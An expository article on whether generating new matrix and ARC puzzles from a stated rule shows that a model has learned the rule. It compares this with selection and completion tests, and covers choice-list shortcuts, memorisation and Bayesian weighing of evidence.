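# Making new puzzles from stated rules as evidence that a model has learned the rules

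## Matrix puzzles, rules and the tasks a model can be set

To solve an abstract reasoning puzzle, one must find an unstated rule and apply it. Psychologists have long used such puzzles to test people, and AI researchers now use them to test machine-learning models, usually by giving the model a puzzle and scoring its answer. Some researchers instead give the model a rule and ask for a new puzzle that obeys it. They reason that a model that can do this has learned the rule, whereas a model that only solves puzzles may have reached the answers some other way. How much success proves depends on what the model was given and what it had to produce. These differences are easiest to see in the matrix puzzle, a format almost a century old.

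The best-known matrix puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. John C. Raven devised the first of them in the 1930s for a study of the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) reports that the study had to reach people who could not read, some of them in noisy workplaces, so the test had to be understandable without words. In the standard form, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of small pictures, called panels, with the bottom-right panel missing, and picks the missing panel from eight candidates. An administrator may point out the right answer to a practice puzzle but never says why it is right, because the test measures the ability to work out the pattern.

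Suppose the panels in the three rows of a puzzle hold (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, ?) objects. The missing panel should hold five. The first row alone would not determine the answer, because three is both one more than two and the sum of one and two. The second row rules out addition, since two and three make five and its third panel holds four.

The commonly used attributes of a panel are the number of objects and their position, type (shape), size and colour. A relation is a pattern that the values of an attribute follow across the panels. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024) defines a rule as a relation applied to an attribute. The rule in the example is "progression by one, applied to number".

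Most of what follows uses four relations, which *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) defines. Constant keeps the value the same along a row, as in (2, 2, 2). Progression raises or lowers it by one or two at every step. Arithmetic makes the third panel's value the sum or difference of the first two, as in (2, 3, 5). Distribute-three puts the same three values in every row but shifts them one place each time, as in (1, 2, 4), (4, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 1).

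Most puzzles combine several rules. For example, the number of objects may rise along each row while their colour stays constant and their sizes follow distribute-three, and the right answer must satisfy all three rules. An attribute without a rule may stay fixed or vary at random as a distraction.

These puzzles don't have to be drawn as pictures. Camposampiero and colleagues write each panel as a short string of numbers, one for each attribute, so a language model can read the puzzle as text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) uses matrices of plain digits that look much like the example above.

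### Programs that write matrix puzzles

Raven designed his matrices by hand, and the standard version of his test has 60. That is enough for testing people but far too few for training a neural network, so researchers write programs that generate puzzles in bulk. The idea of mass-producing puzzles predates this use. Yang and Kunda describe a 1986 experiment in which the psychologists Hornke and Habon reduced puzzle-writing to a sequence of choices from fixed menus, hired university students to make the choices, and produced 648 matrices.

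Two datasets dominate the machine-learning work. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced the first, PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. It has about 1.2 million puzzles. A rule in PGM is one of 29 possible triples, each consisting of a relation, a kind of object (shape or line) and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] makes the shapes steadily darker or lighter. The relations are progression, three logical operations (AND, OR and XOR) and "consistent union", which is PGM's version of distribute-three. When XOR is applied to position, the third panel has an object in a given place if exactly one of the first two panels has an object there.

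The program builds a puzzle in four steps:

1. It picks between one and four triples at random.
2. It picks values for the attributes in those triples, within the limits that the relations set. Under progression, for example, the values must increase along the row or column but are otherwise free.
3. It fills in the remaining attributes, either with one fixed value throughout or with random values, and makes sure that no further rule creeps in by accident.
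4. It draws the pixels.

The other dataset is RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. Yang and Kunda used the source code of its generator to list how it differs from PGM. RAVEN has seven layouts, including a single object in the centre, a three-by-three grid of objects and one shape inside another. Its rules always run along rows, while PGM's may also run down columns. A PGM puzzle can have a single rule, but a RAVEN puzzle has four: one each for type, size and colour, and one for either number or position, because separate rules for those two would tend to conflict. A later version, I-RAVEN, keeps RAVEN's matrices but replaces its flawed choice lists.

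Camposampiero and colleagues describe how their program, which extends I-RAVEN, fills in a progression. Suppose each row has three panels, values run from 0 to 9 and the step is plus one. The program draws the last value of each row first, so the puzzle's answer is set before the rest of the third row. It draws from the range 2 to 9, because a lower value would make the first panel negative. If it draws 3, 4 and 5, counting back by one gives (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5), which are the rows of the running example. Treating these values as numbers of objects and removing the last panel completes the puzzle.

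Because the rule is chosen before the panels are made, each puzzle comes with an exact label of the rules behind it. Researchers can therefore keep some rules, called held-out rules, out of the training data and use them only for testing. Barrett and colleagues define a correct answer as one consistent with the process that made the puzzle, so solving a puzzle amounts to running that process backwards. Making valid puzzles from a stated rule is not remarkable in itself, since a short program can do it. A model that does this without being given such a program is more interesting, because it had to learn the relations from examples.

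### Five tasks from one puzzle

Researchers can set a model at least five tasks with the same kind of matrix, and the literature does not always distinguish between them. Here they are in terms of the running example.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The eight panels (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, ?) and a choice list | The label of the candidate with five objects |
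| Completion | The same eight panels and no list | A panel with five objects |
| Generation with no instruction | A signal to start | Nine panels that follow some rule |
| Rule-conditioned generation | The rule "the number of objects rises by one along each row" | Nine panels that follow this rule |
| Inventing a new rule | The format, perhaps with examples of known rules | A rule outside the known set, and a puzzle that obeys it |

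Raven's original task is to select the missing panel from a set of candidates. With eight options, a random guess is right one time in eight, and a model can succeed by ranking the candidates without generating a panel itself.

In completion, the model must produce the missing panel without a list of candidates. More than one answer can be right. If number is the only attribute with a rule and the panel needs five shapes, five small triangles and five large squares are both correct. Basioti, Sahu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenVP* that some solvers combine completion with selection, drawing a panel and then returning the listed candidate closest to it. Such a solver's score is a selection score, even though the model also produced a panel.

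In generation with no instruction, a model trained on many finished puzzles must produce a new one. Wang and colleagues set this task alongside completion, using puzzles in which one of 40 rules applies to all three rows. The model isn't given a particular rule to follow, so there is no right answer to compare its output with. They instead check whether any one of the 40 rules holds in every row. A model would pass by producing (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), or nine panels whose objects all share a colour. It could also pass every time by using only a few easy rules, so success is weak evidence that it has learned any particular rule.

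Rule-conditioned generation closes that gap because the tester chooses the rule. The output need not resemble the running example. The matrix (4, 5, 6), (1, 2, 3), (6, 7, 8) also obeys the rule, and a model that grasps the rule well should be able to produce many such matrices. Blanking out the last panel gives a complete item, meaning a test question with its intended answer. The model usually does not have to write the seven wrong answers for a multiple-choice list.

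In selection and completion tasks, the model has to infer the rule from the panels. When it makes a new puzzle, it is given the rule, often as a code that marks one relation for each attribute, so it doesn't have to infer anything from a given puzzle. The task instead tests whether the model has learned which pattern each code stands for, since a code such as the one for "progression" has only the meaning the model learned in training.

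Inventing a new rule is a separate task, because the model has to come up with the relation as well as the panels. If the four relations above are the known set, a new one might be "the third panel has as many objects as whichever of the first two has more", which gives (1, 3, 3), (4, 2, 4), (2, 5, 5). None of the four relations fits these rows. The tester needs a way to decide whether the relation is new and whether a solver could find it.

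Held-out rules are a borderline case between the last two tasks. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept five of their 40 rules out of training to see whether a model that had learned a relation such as constant on some attributes could apply it to another. The held-out rules are new to the model, but the researchers invented them, so generating a puzzle for one on request is still rule-conditioned generation, though a harder form of it.

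### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

Matrix puzzles draw their rules from a short list. Chollet (2019) tried to avoid such a list with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test for both people and machines presented in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC has 1,000 puzzles, which Chollet calls tasks, each with a different rule.

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the same transformation turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and must build the matching output, including its height and width. Grids range from one cell to 30 by 30, and each cell is one of ten colours. The original rules allow three attempts, and only an exact match counts. This is completion in the sense used above, because the solver has to infer the rule and has no list of choices.

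Moffitt (2025) puts one of these rules into words in *ARC-GEN*. The input has three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a light blue background of 15 by 15 cells. In the output, the same rectangles have green borders one cell wide, and their holes are yellow. The solver sees only the grids, not the rule.

Chollet deliberately wrote most of the tasks by hand, because if one program had produced them all, a developer could work out that program and solve every task without general ability. But each task has only a handful of pairs, which is very little to train on or experiment with, and other researchers have since written programs that generate more pairs. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote two programs for each of the 400 tasks in ARC's training set.

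One is a generator, which returns a new pair of grids that follows the task's rule each time it runs. For the pink rectangles, the generator picks sizes and places at random, tries again if the rectangles overlap, cuts some holes, and paints the input and output side by side. The other program is a verifier, which takes any valid input grid for that task and computes the correct output. Hodel runs the verifier on each generated input and keeps the pair only if the two programs' outputs match. This check catches cases where the random choices have spoiled the puzzle, but not a misreading of the rule that both programs share. Hodel acknowledges that it also does not guarantee a puzzle people can solve.

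Two generators for the same task can also differ in breadth, the range of valid puzzles they can produce. Hodel deliberately loosened whatever the rule did not seem to require, so Hodel's generator for the rectangles task varies the number and colours of the rectangles and the size of the grid. Moffitt's generator for the same task produces three pink rectangles on a 15-by-15 grid by default, because Moffitt aimed to imitate the original examples.

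Both of these generate new examples of an existing rule. Writing a new ARC task requires inventing a rule, which researchers have also tried to automate. Moffitt describes BARC, a system that alters and recombines seed programs for existing tasks to produce many thousands of variations. In 2019, Chollet had proposed a more ambitious system in which a "teacher" program keeps learning and generates tasks that are new and difficult for a given "student" program but still within its reach.

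## What choosing the right answer leaves open

A model that picks the right panel from a list of eight may have worked out the rule, but it may instead have guessed, used a clue in the list, or seen the puzzle during training.

Guessing is the easiest of these to account for, because testers know how often it succeeds. A solver that guesses on all 20 puzzles in a test, with one chance in eight on each, has only about one chance in 20,000 of getting ten or more right. If a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of the puzzles and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, so a score of 50% corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers. But the formula assumes that a solver that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any of the eight candidates. A solver that can rule out six wrong answers without using the rule will guess right half the time, and one that can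 rule out all seven will always be right.

### The flaw in RAVEN's choice lists

RAVEN's program made each wrong answer by copying the right one and changing one attribute. As Basioti and colleagues point out, this fills the list with near misses, which ought to make the test harder. It also makes the right answer the common template for the whole list. Suppose the right answer to the running example is five small grey triangles. A list made in RAVEN's way might look like this:

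| Candidate | Number | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | triangle | small | black |
| 2 | 4 | triangle | small | grey |
| 3 | 5 | square | small | grey |
| 4 | 5 | triangle | large | grey |
| 5 | 6 | triangle | small | grey |
| 6 | 5 | triangle | small | grey |
| 7 | 5 | circle | small | grey |
| 8 | 5 | triangle | small | white |

A solver can find the right answer without looking at the matrix, by taking the most common value in each column. Six candidates have five objects, six have triangles, seven have small objects and six have grey ones. Only candidate 6 has all four of these values, and it is the right answer. The same method would have worked under any other rule.

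Neural networks learn this shortcut on their own. Odouard and Mitchell (2022) report in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that networks trained on the choice lists alone reached over 90% accuracy. People who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%.

Odouard and Mitchell tested two RAVEN solvers, MRNet and SCL, that couldn't rely on the vote because they score each candidate separately. MRNet scored 73% on ordinary RAVEN test puzzles and SCL scored 89%. Odouard and Mitchell then wrote 290 new puzzles by hand that applied sameness and progression to a wider range of attributes. MRNet's score fell to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and SCL's fell to 62% and 68%. Both failed a sample puzzle that used the rule from the running example, in which the number of objects rises along each row. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar formats, since some of the new puzzles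 were unlike anything in the training data (one required the inner shape to match the outer one) and Odouard and Mitchell didn't test the puzzles on people. Even so, SCL was much worse at applying progression than its 89% on the standard test suggests.

Tests for people have the same weakness. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, describe a strategy called counting, in which the test-taker picks the candidate that shares the most features with the others. Counting finds the right answer to about half the items in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices without using the matrix. In four newer tests, it works for 35% to 75% of the items. von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, tracked the eye movements of 300 people and found that those with higher reasoning ability spent more of their time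 on the matrix before turning to the options. This is what one would expect of people who work out the answer before looking for it. The test score alone doesn't show which approach a person used.

### Repairing the lists

Sheng Hu and colleagues replaced RAVEN's answer lists in I-RAVEN, using a procedure called the Attribute Bisection Tree. The program starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed. It then doubles the list twice more, changing a different attribute each time, to give eight candidates. If the changes are from five objects to four, triangles to squares and grey to black, the list contains every combination of these values. Half the candidates have five objects and half have four, so the vote on number is tied, as are the votes on shape and colour. Shi, Li and Xue (2024) report in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* that models trained only on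 I-RAVEN's answer lists do little better than random guessing.

RAVEN-FAIR, by Yaniv Benny and colleagues, builds each list of answers one candidate at a time. To add a candidate, the program copies any one already on the list, right or wrong, and changes one attribute. Many wrong answers are therefore variants of other wrong answers, and they are no longer all made directly from the right one.

These repairs stop the vote, but a selection score still depends on which wrong answers are on the list. Shi and colleagues trained several models to predict the missing panel without seeing a choice list, then had each model pick the candidate closest to its prediction. One model, a Transformer, scored 40.1% with RAVEN's lists and 64.0% with I-RAVEN's. The datasets differ only in their candidates, so the extra 24 points can't come from a better grasp of the rules. I-RAVEN's wrong answers are less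 similar to the right one, so a blurred or partly wrong prediction is more likely to be closest to the right candidate.

A list of options may also give away the answer to one model but not to another. HellaSwag, a language test in which a model picks the best ending for a passage, had so many clues in its options that other researchers extracted a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the passage. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag had looked cleaner because earlier tests had only prompted models with the options, without training them to exploit the clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) finds a similar problem in legal questions screened to remove those that a model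 could answer from the options alone. On the questions that remained, Amazon's Nova Pro did no better than chance without the question text, but other models could still use clues in the options.

### Language models with and without options

Even when the options contain a clue to the right answer, a model that can also read the question may not use it. Researchers can get better, though not conclusive, evidence by giving a model the same questions with and without the options. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with 2,576 medical questions, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without the options.

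*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared models choosing from a list of answers with the same models writing a program to compute the answer. Often a model worked out the same wrong value in both conditions, but when it had a list, it chose the nearest option, which was correct. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its value was not among the options. The gap between the two formats was still 12 to 27 points after correcting for guessing and removing faulty questions.

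When the model sees the options also matters. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) covers 27 language models and 15 sets of questions. Multiple choice remained a good guide to performance as long as the models reasoned before the options appeared. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results.

Shortcuts account for only part of the gap, because options also clarify the question, and some questions make little sense without them. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer, which removed more than half of their two datasets. Accuracy still fell by over 20% without the options on the questions they kept from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so unclear wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

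Seeing the options can also lead a model to a wrong answer, so a wrong choice, like a right one, is imperfect evidence of what the model can do. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, compared multiple-choice and free answers to the same questions, leaving out free answers that were partly correct. Models were right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and right only in free answers in 6%. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer from the list.

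### Remembered puzzles

A model may also answer a fixed puzzle correctly by recalling the answer instead of working it out, if the puzzle and its answer were posted online and ended up in its training data. One way to check for this is to test the model on puzzles that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set riddles, ciphers and logic problems for one another. Each puzzle has a posting date and an answer that its author accepted, and models must answer in their own words. Sharma and colleagues gave nine models the same 255 puzzles, 56 of them posted in May or June 2026. Every model did worse on these recent puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by anywhere from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7.

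The drops on recent puzzles are only weak evidence of memorisation. With only 56 recent puzzles, just three of the drops exceed twice their standard error. Two of those belong to Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose training data runs into June 2026 and so may include the recent puzzles, which makes lack of exposure a poor explanation for their drops. The recent puzzles may also be harder, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate this explanation from memorisation.

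Sharma and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 100 puzzles whose questions include images. Without the images, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell 24 points to 32%, and GPT-6.1's fell 35 points to 28%. Like showing a solver only the choice list, this test removes something the solution should require and measures how much of the score remains. Memory doesn't seem to explain GPT-6.1's remaining score, since without images it did no worse on puzzles posted after its cutoff (31.6%) than on those from 2020 or earlier (25.5%). The researchers infer that the text alone is enough to solve roughly a third of the puzzles. Only 20 of the 100 puzzles were recent, so the comparison by date could miss a modest effect of memory.

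### Fresh puzzles without a list

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for models to make whole puzzles. A short program can write unlimited new matrix puzzles, so a solver can't have memorised them. Without the choice list, the solver has to produce the answer itself and has no options to vote on or eliminate. Both changes are easy to make, and the tester still knows the right answer in advance, whereas a puzzle made by a model needs a checker.

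Psychologists have already changed some tests so that people construct the answer instead of choosing it. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* describes formats in which people draw the missing panel or build it by clicking. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* cites evidence that having people construct the answer makes a matrix test a better measure of reasoning.

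Both changes are needed, because new puzzles alone would still come with a list of answers. RAVEN's test puzzles were new to the networks that solved them by voting. Voting still worked because the same program wrote the training and test lists, with the same flaw. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots 150 questions about a single day's news, with and without answer options. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but the study treats the multiple-choice scores as upper bounds on what they could do without options.

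A model that completes a puzzle instead of choosing an answer can still rely on memory if the puzzle is old, and free answers are harder to grade. In Puzzling-Bench, an exact match with the reference answer caught only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues counted as correct. A language model had to judge the rest. Three different judges agreed on at least 95% of verdicts, but in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, changing the judge moved scores by up to 14.7 points on the rating scale. Matrix puzzles written as numbers largely avoid this difficulty because a program can compare the values that matter.

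Fresh completion puzzles are therefore a serious alternative to generating puzzles as a test. Their main weakness is that a solver can produce the right panel by the wrong method. In the running example, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, ?), the method "one more than the largest number shown" gives five, which is correct. On (4, 5, 6), (6, 7, 8), (1, 2, ?), it gives nine, when the answer is three. A tester can catch this mistake by varying the numbers, but a thousand new puzzles would not reveal it if the last row always held the largest values. New puzzles therefore also need to vary in ways that expose wrong methods.

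Odouard and Mitchell found a possible case of this in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where solvers must produce each answer rather than choose it from a list. They took a program that had come second in a public competition and picked out tasks it had solved, including one that required moving every object to a red boundary. They then wrote 12 new tasks that used the idea of a boundary in other ways. The program solved only one of them, with three attempts at each. It solved four of 14 variations of a task about top and bottom. These numbers are small, and Odouard and Mitchell offer them only as an illustration, but they show that solving one task can be weak evidence that a program will solve another built on the same idea.

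A completion task also gives the solver most of the puzzle. If every panel in the running example holds small grey triangles, a solver that copies the panel next to the gap gets the shape, size and colour right and only the number wrong. In rule-conditioned generation, the model has no panels to copy, so it must produce the constant attributes as well as the changing one.

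## The argument from making puzzles to knowing the rules

Basioti and colleagues, whose system GenVP makes whole matrix puzzles, hold that researchers can assess a model's understanding of a rule by asking it for a complete puzzle that follows the rule. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model sees no choice list, so it can't find the answer by comparing candidates.
2. The puzzle is new, so the model can't have recalled it.
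3. A model without the rule would be very unlikely to produce a valid puzzle by luck.
4. The best explanation of success is therefore that the model has learned the rule and can use it.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it fails if it leaves out another explanation. The tester controls what the model sees, and so can be certain that the model had no list of choices. The tester can be less certain that a puzzle is new in more than appearance, because it may be an old one with the triangles changed to squares, and a model could make that change without having learned the rule.

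*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) offers some evidence on how much copying matters. The researchers gave five language models the example pairs from an ARC task and asked for a new pair that follows the same rule. The models had to work out the rule from the examples, which is harder than generating a pair from a stated rule. A verifier program of the kind Hodel wrote then checked each pair. On 400 public tasks, the models succeeded 65% to 88% of the time. The test already rejected copies of the examples in the prompt. Also excluding exact matches with a published collection of about 250 generated pairs per task lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points. Exact copying therefore explains few of the successes, although a lightly altered copy of a published pair would still have counted.

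The same models succeeded only 23% to 56% of the time on 50 new tasks that the team wrote by hand. The drop could be because the new tasks are probably harder than the public ones, or because at least one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, had reportedly trained on the public tasks.

### What success could show

The weakest conclusion one might draw from success is that the model isn't merely recalling puzzles. This requires only good evidence that its puzzles are new, which a model could provide by combining rows from several puzzles it remembers.

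A stronger conclusion is that the model contains information that functions as the rule. The counts rise along each row when the tester asks for a progression in number, and the sizes change instead when the tester asks for one in size. The rule holds whether the objects are triangles or circles. This conclusion does not depend on whether the model stores the rule as a sentence, a formula or a pattern of connection strengths.

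Describing the rules to a model may help it only over a narrow range of rules. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a model to solve Sudoku-like puzzles with extra rules and gave it symbolic descriptions of those rules. It scored 99% on new combinations of rules it had trained on. But on rules whose components had never appeared together in training, it did worse than a model that received no information about the rules. The study tested only solving puzzles, but a generator that receives its rules as codes could have the same weakness.

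A model can also state a rule correctly but fail to use it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a model playing a game in which floor tiles turn a key or change its colour. The model identified a colour tile when one first appeared in all four of its plays, but in three of them it still walked to the goal with the key in the wrong colour and lost a life. The paper concludes that the model could state plausible rules without an account accurate enough to guide its play.

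A model may make little use of a rule even when the prompt states it. *Witness* (2026) tested two models on a set of interactive puzzle games, giving them either the written rules of each game or, as a control, general advice of the same length. With the rules, Anthropic's Opus-5 solved every level in all 40 runs and scored 34 points higher than with the advice. Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker player, gained one point. A model that produces a valid puzzle from a stated rule has at least been able to use the rule.

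The strongest conclusion one could draw is that the model understands the rule. People disagree about what counts as understanding, but most accounts require more than making valid examples. Odouard and Mitchell borrow the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's definition of a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". Generation is central to that definition, but they also expect a system that understands a concept to recognise it in both concrete and abstract forms. Someone who understands "the number of objects rises by one" should be able to spot a row that breaks this rule. A model that makes valid puzzles but fails such closely related tests has what some researchers call "potemkin" understanding.

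### How unlikely a lucky puzzle is

Suppose every panel holds one object with one of seven shapes, the rule keeps shape constant along each row, and a program picks the shapes at random. The first panel in a row can have any shape, and the second and third each match it with probability 1/7, so the row obeys the rule with probability 1/49. All three rows obey it with probability (1/49)³, or 1 in 117,649. A random guess from eight candidates is right 1 time in 8, nearly 15,000 times as often.

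This figure depends on how much of the puzzle the rule constrains. The table gives the chances for four rules, using seven shapes for the shape rules and one to nine objects per panel for the number rules.

| What the rule requires in each row | Chance for one row | Chance for all three rows |
|---|---|---|
| The first and third panels have different shapes | 6 in 7 | 63% |
| The number of objects never falls | 165 in 729 | about 1 in 86 |
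| All three panels have the same shape | 1 in 49 | 1 in 117,649 |
| The number of objects rises by one at each step | 7 in 729 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

Random panels would satisfy the loosest rule in the table more often than not, so a valid puzzle for that rule is no evidence against luck. Each added rule makes success by luck less likely, because the chances multiply. RAVEN has five shapes, six sizes and ten colours, as Yang, Sanyal and colleagues report in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022). If each panel holds one object and all three attributes must stay constant along each row, random choices produce a valid row about once in 90,000 attempts and a valid matrix about once in 729 trillion.

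The number of attempts matters too. A program that drew a million random matrices would produce eight or nine that keep shape constant in every row. If a researcher showed only those, they would look impressive. The evidence is the share of requests that a model gets right, which a selection of its best puzzles doesn't show.

But random drawing is a weak alternative explanation, because a trained model has habits, and some habits satisfy a rule by coincidence. A model that always draws nine identical triangles will satisfy "constant" every time. The tester can guard against this by varying the request. If each request is equally likely to be for constant, progression, arithmetic or distribute-three, this model will pass a quarter of the time, and its chance of passing ten requests in a row is about one in a million. A model that always puts one, two and three objects in each row would do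 better, because this pattern satisfies both progression and arithmetic (one plus two is three). It would pass half of the requests for a rule on number, and its chance of passing ten in a row is 1 in 1,024.

In their ARC experiment, Beger and colleagues noticed that models often produced the simplest valid examples they could. Even when both pass the checker, a small, plain grid is weaker evidence than a complicated one, because it gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake and fits more rules.

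### How much one success is worth

A low chance of lucky success doesn't by itself make it probable that the model has the rule. The tester also has to ask how often a model with a shortcut would succeed. Bayes' theorem combines these considerations:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result if the model learned the rule ÷ chance of the result if it uses a shortcut)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of one means the result is not evidence either way. Suppose the tester starts with even odds, a 50% probability each for "learned the rule" and "uses a shortcut". The following numbers are illustrative.

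| | Selection test | Generation test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the model learned the rule | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Chance of passing if it uses a shortcut | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 3 |
| Probability that it learned the rule, after a pass | 51% | 75% |
| Probability that it learned the rule, after a failure | 33% | 12.5% |

If the tester starts at even odds that the model has learned the rule, a pass on the selection test barely changes those odds, because the shortcut works nearly as well as the rule. The generation test is slightly harder for a model that has learned the rule, but one pass on it shifts the odds as much as about 20 independent passes on the selection test.

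The 0.90 for a selection shortcut is realistic for RAVEN, where networks that saw only the choice lists scored above 90%. The 0.3 for generation is much harder to estimate, and the strength of the argument depends on it. If the only alternative to having learned the rule were drawing at random, the 0.3 would become 1 in 117,649, and a single pass would multiply the odds by more than 100,000. If the alternative were a method that reworks remembered puzzles and succeeds 85% of the time, the ratio would be 1.06, no better than for selection. The tester therefore can't just calculate the probability of passing by luck, but has to think of the best method a model could use without the rule and choose requests on which that method would fail.

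The starting probability also matters. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model has learned the rule should raise that to 25% after the model passes the generation test.

### Ten puzzles from one template

When one pass multiplies the odds by three, ten passes multiply them by 3^10, to 59,049 to one, only if the ten results are independent. This means that once we know whether the model has the rule or a shortcut, the result on one puzzle doesn't help us predict the next.

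Ten requests built from the same template don't meet this condition. Suppose each asks for small grey triangles whose number rises by one along the row. A model that remembers one matrix of this kind can add the same number of objects to every panel, which preserves the progression, or reorder the rows. If either shortcut works for one request, it will probably work for the others. In the extreme case, the 0.3 in the table means that 30% of shortcuts always work on this template, and the 0.9 means that 90% of models that have learned the rule always pass on it. Ten passes are then as likely as one, so the likelihood ratio is still three.

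Real results fall between full independence and this extreme. Beger and colleagues tested each ARC rule in five ways. The model had to generate a pair, write a program for the rule, judge pairs, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 46.6% of tasks, whereas its scores on the separate tests would imply only 34.0% if the results were independent. The model tends to pass several tests on the same rule because some rules are easier than others, so a second pass on an easy rule adds less evidence than the first.

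Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and ran ten fresh versions of the tests for each. In the generation test, they added each valid pair to the examples and told the model not to copy or slightly alter earlier ones. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 tasks. Some failures were expected because the researchers chose tasks the model had just passed, and its answers vary from run to run even on an identical question. But the result shows that passing once can overstate how reliably a model uses a rule.

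A tester with a fixed number of requests learns more by changing the relation, the attribute and the layout than by changing only the starting values, because a trick that still works after all of those changes must reproduce much of what the rule does.

### Older forms of the idea

People often support the argument with a line by the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman left it on his last blackboard at Caltech before his death in 1988, according to Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*. The blackboard also had the advice *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved*, which Colosimo (2012) uses as a title.

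The argument from making puzzles assumes that anyone who can create a thing understands it. Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", doesn't support this, because taken literally it means only that anyone who understands a thing can create it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) opens with Feynman's line, but its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", denies that creating a thing implies understanding it. Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today* takes Feynman to have meant the more demanding ability to take a thing apart, rebuild it and know where it would break. By that standard, making a valid puzzle would show at most the ability to rebuild.

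Linguistics has a more careful version of this argument. A generative grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that produces the well-formed sentences of a language and no others. Noam Chomsky made such grammars central to linguistics in the 1950s, partly because speakers constantly produce and accept sentences they have never heard, which a memorised stock of sentences can't explain.

Berko applied this reasoning in an experiment with children in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). A child may have memorised the plural "witches", but can't have memorised "gutches" as the plural of the made-up word "gutch". Berko showed children aged four to seven pictures of imaginary creatures and objects. The best-known picture shows a bird-like animal, called a "wug", and then two of them. When asked to complete the sentence "There are two ...", 91% of the children said "wugs".

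Berko saw another possible explanation for this success. English plurals end in an *s* sound (hops), a *z* sound (bids) or an extra syllable (glasses). After the *g* in "wug", the sound patterns of English allow *z* but not *s*. A child who knew only that plurals need some hissing sound would get "wugs" right without knowing how to choose between the endings. Berko therefore also used made-up words such as "lun" and "tor", after which English allows either sound, as in "hens" and "hence", so that knowing only to add a hissing sound would not guarantee the right answer. The children still gave the right plural 79% to 86% of the time on words of this kind.

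The experiment also showed the limits of the children's rule. While 91% could form the plural of "glass", only 36% could form the plural of "tass", a made-up word that rhymes with it. Most of the rest confidently said "one tass, two tass". The children knew some plurals with the extra syllable but hadn't extended the pattern to new words, and Berko concluded that their rule for plurals differed from the adult one. A test with only words like "wug" would not have revealed this difference.

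Berko's claim matches the middle conclusion above, that the speaker carries information that works as the rule. The children knew the rule "albeit unconsciously", and nobody asked them to state it. But the test is closer to completion than to making a whole puzzle, because the child receives the word and adds only the ending. *On the Roles of External Knowledge Representations* discusses a closer counterpart to making puzzles, a type of task from the Educational Testing Service called "generating examples", in which test-takers produce examples that meet stated conditions.

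### Building test items from a theory

Psychologists also make matrix puzzles from rules, but for a different purpose. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) reports that five types of rule account for almost all the puzzles in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices.

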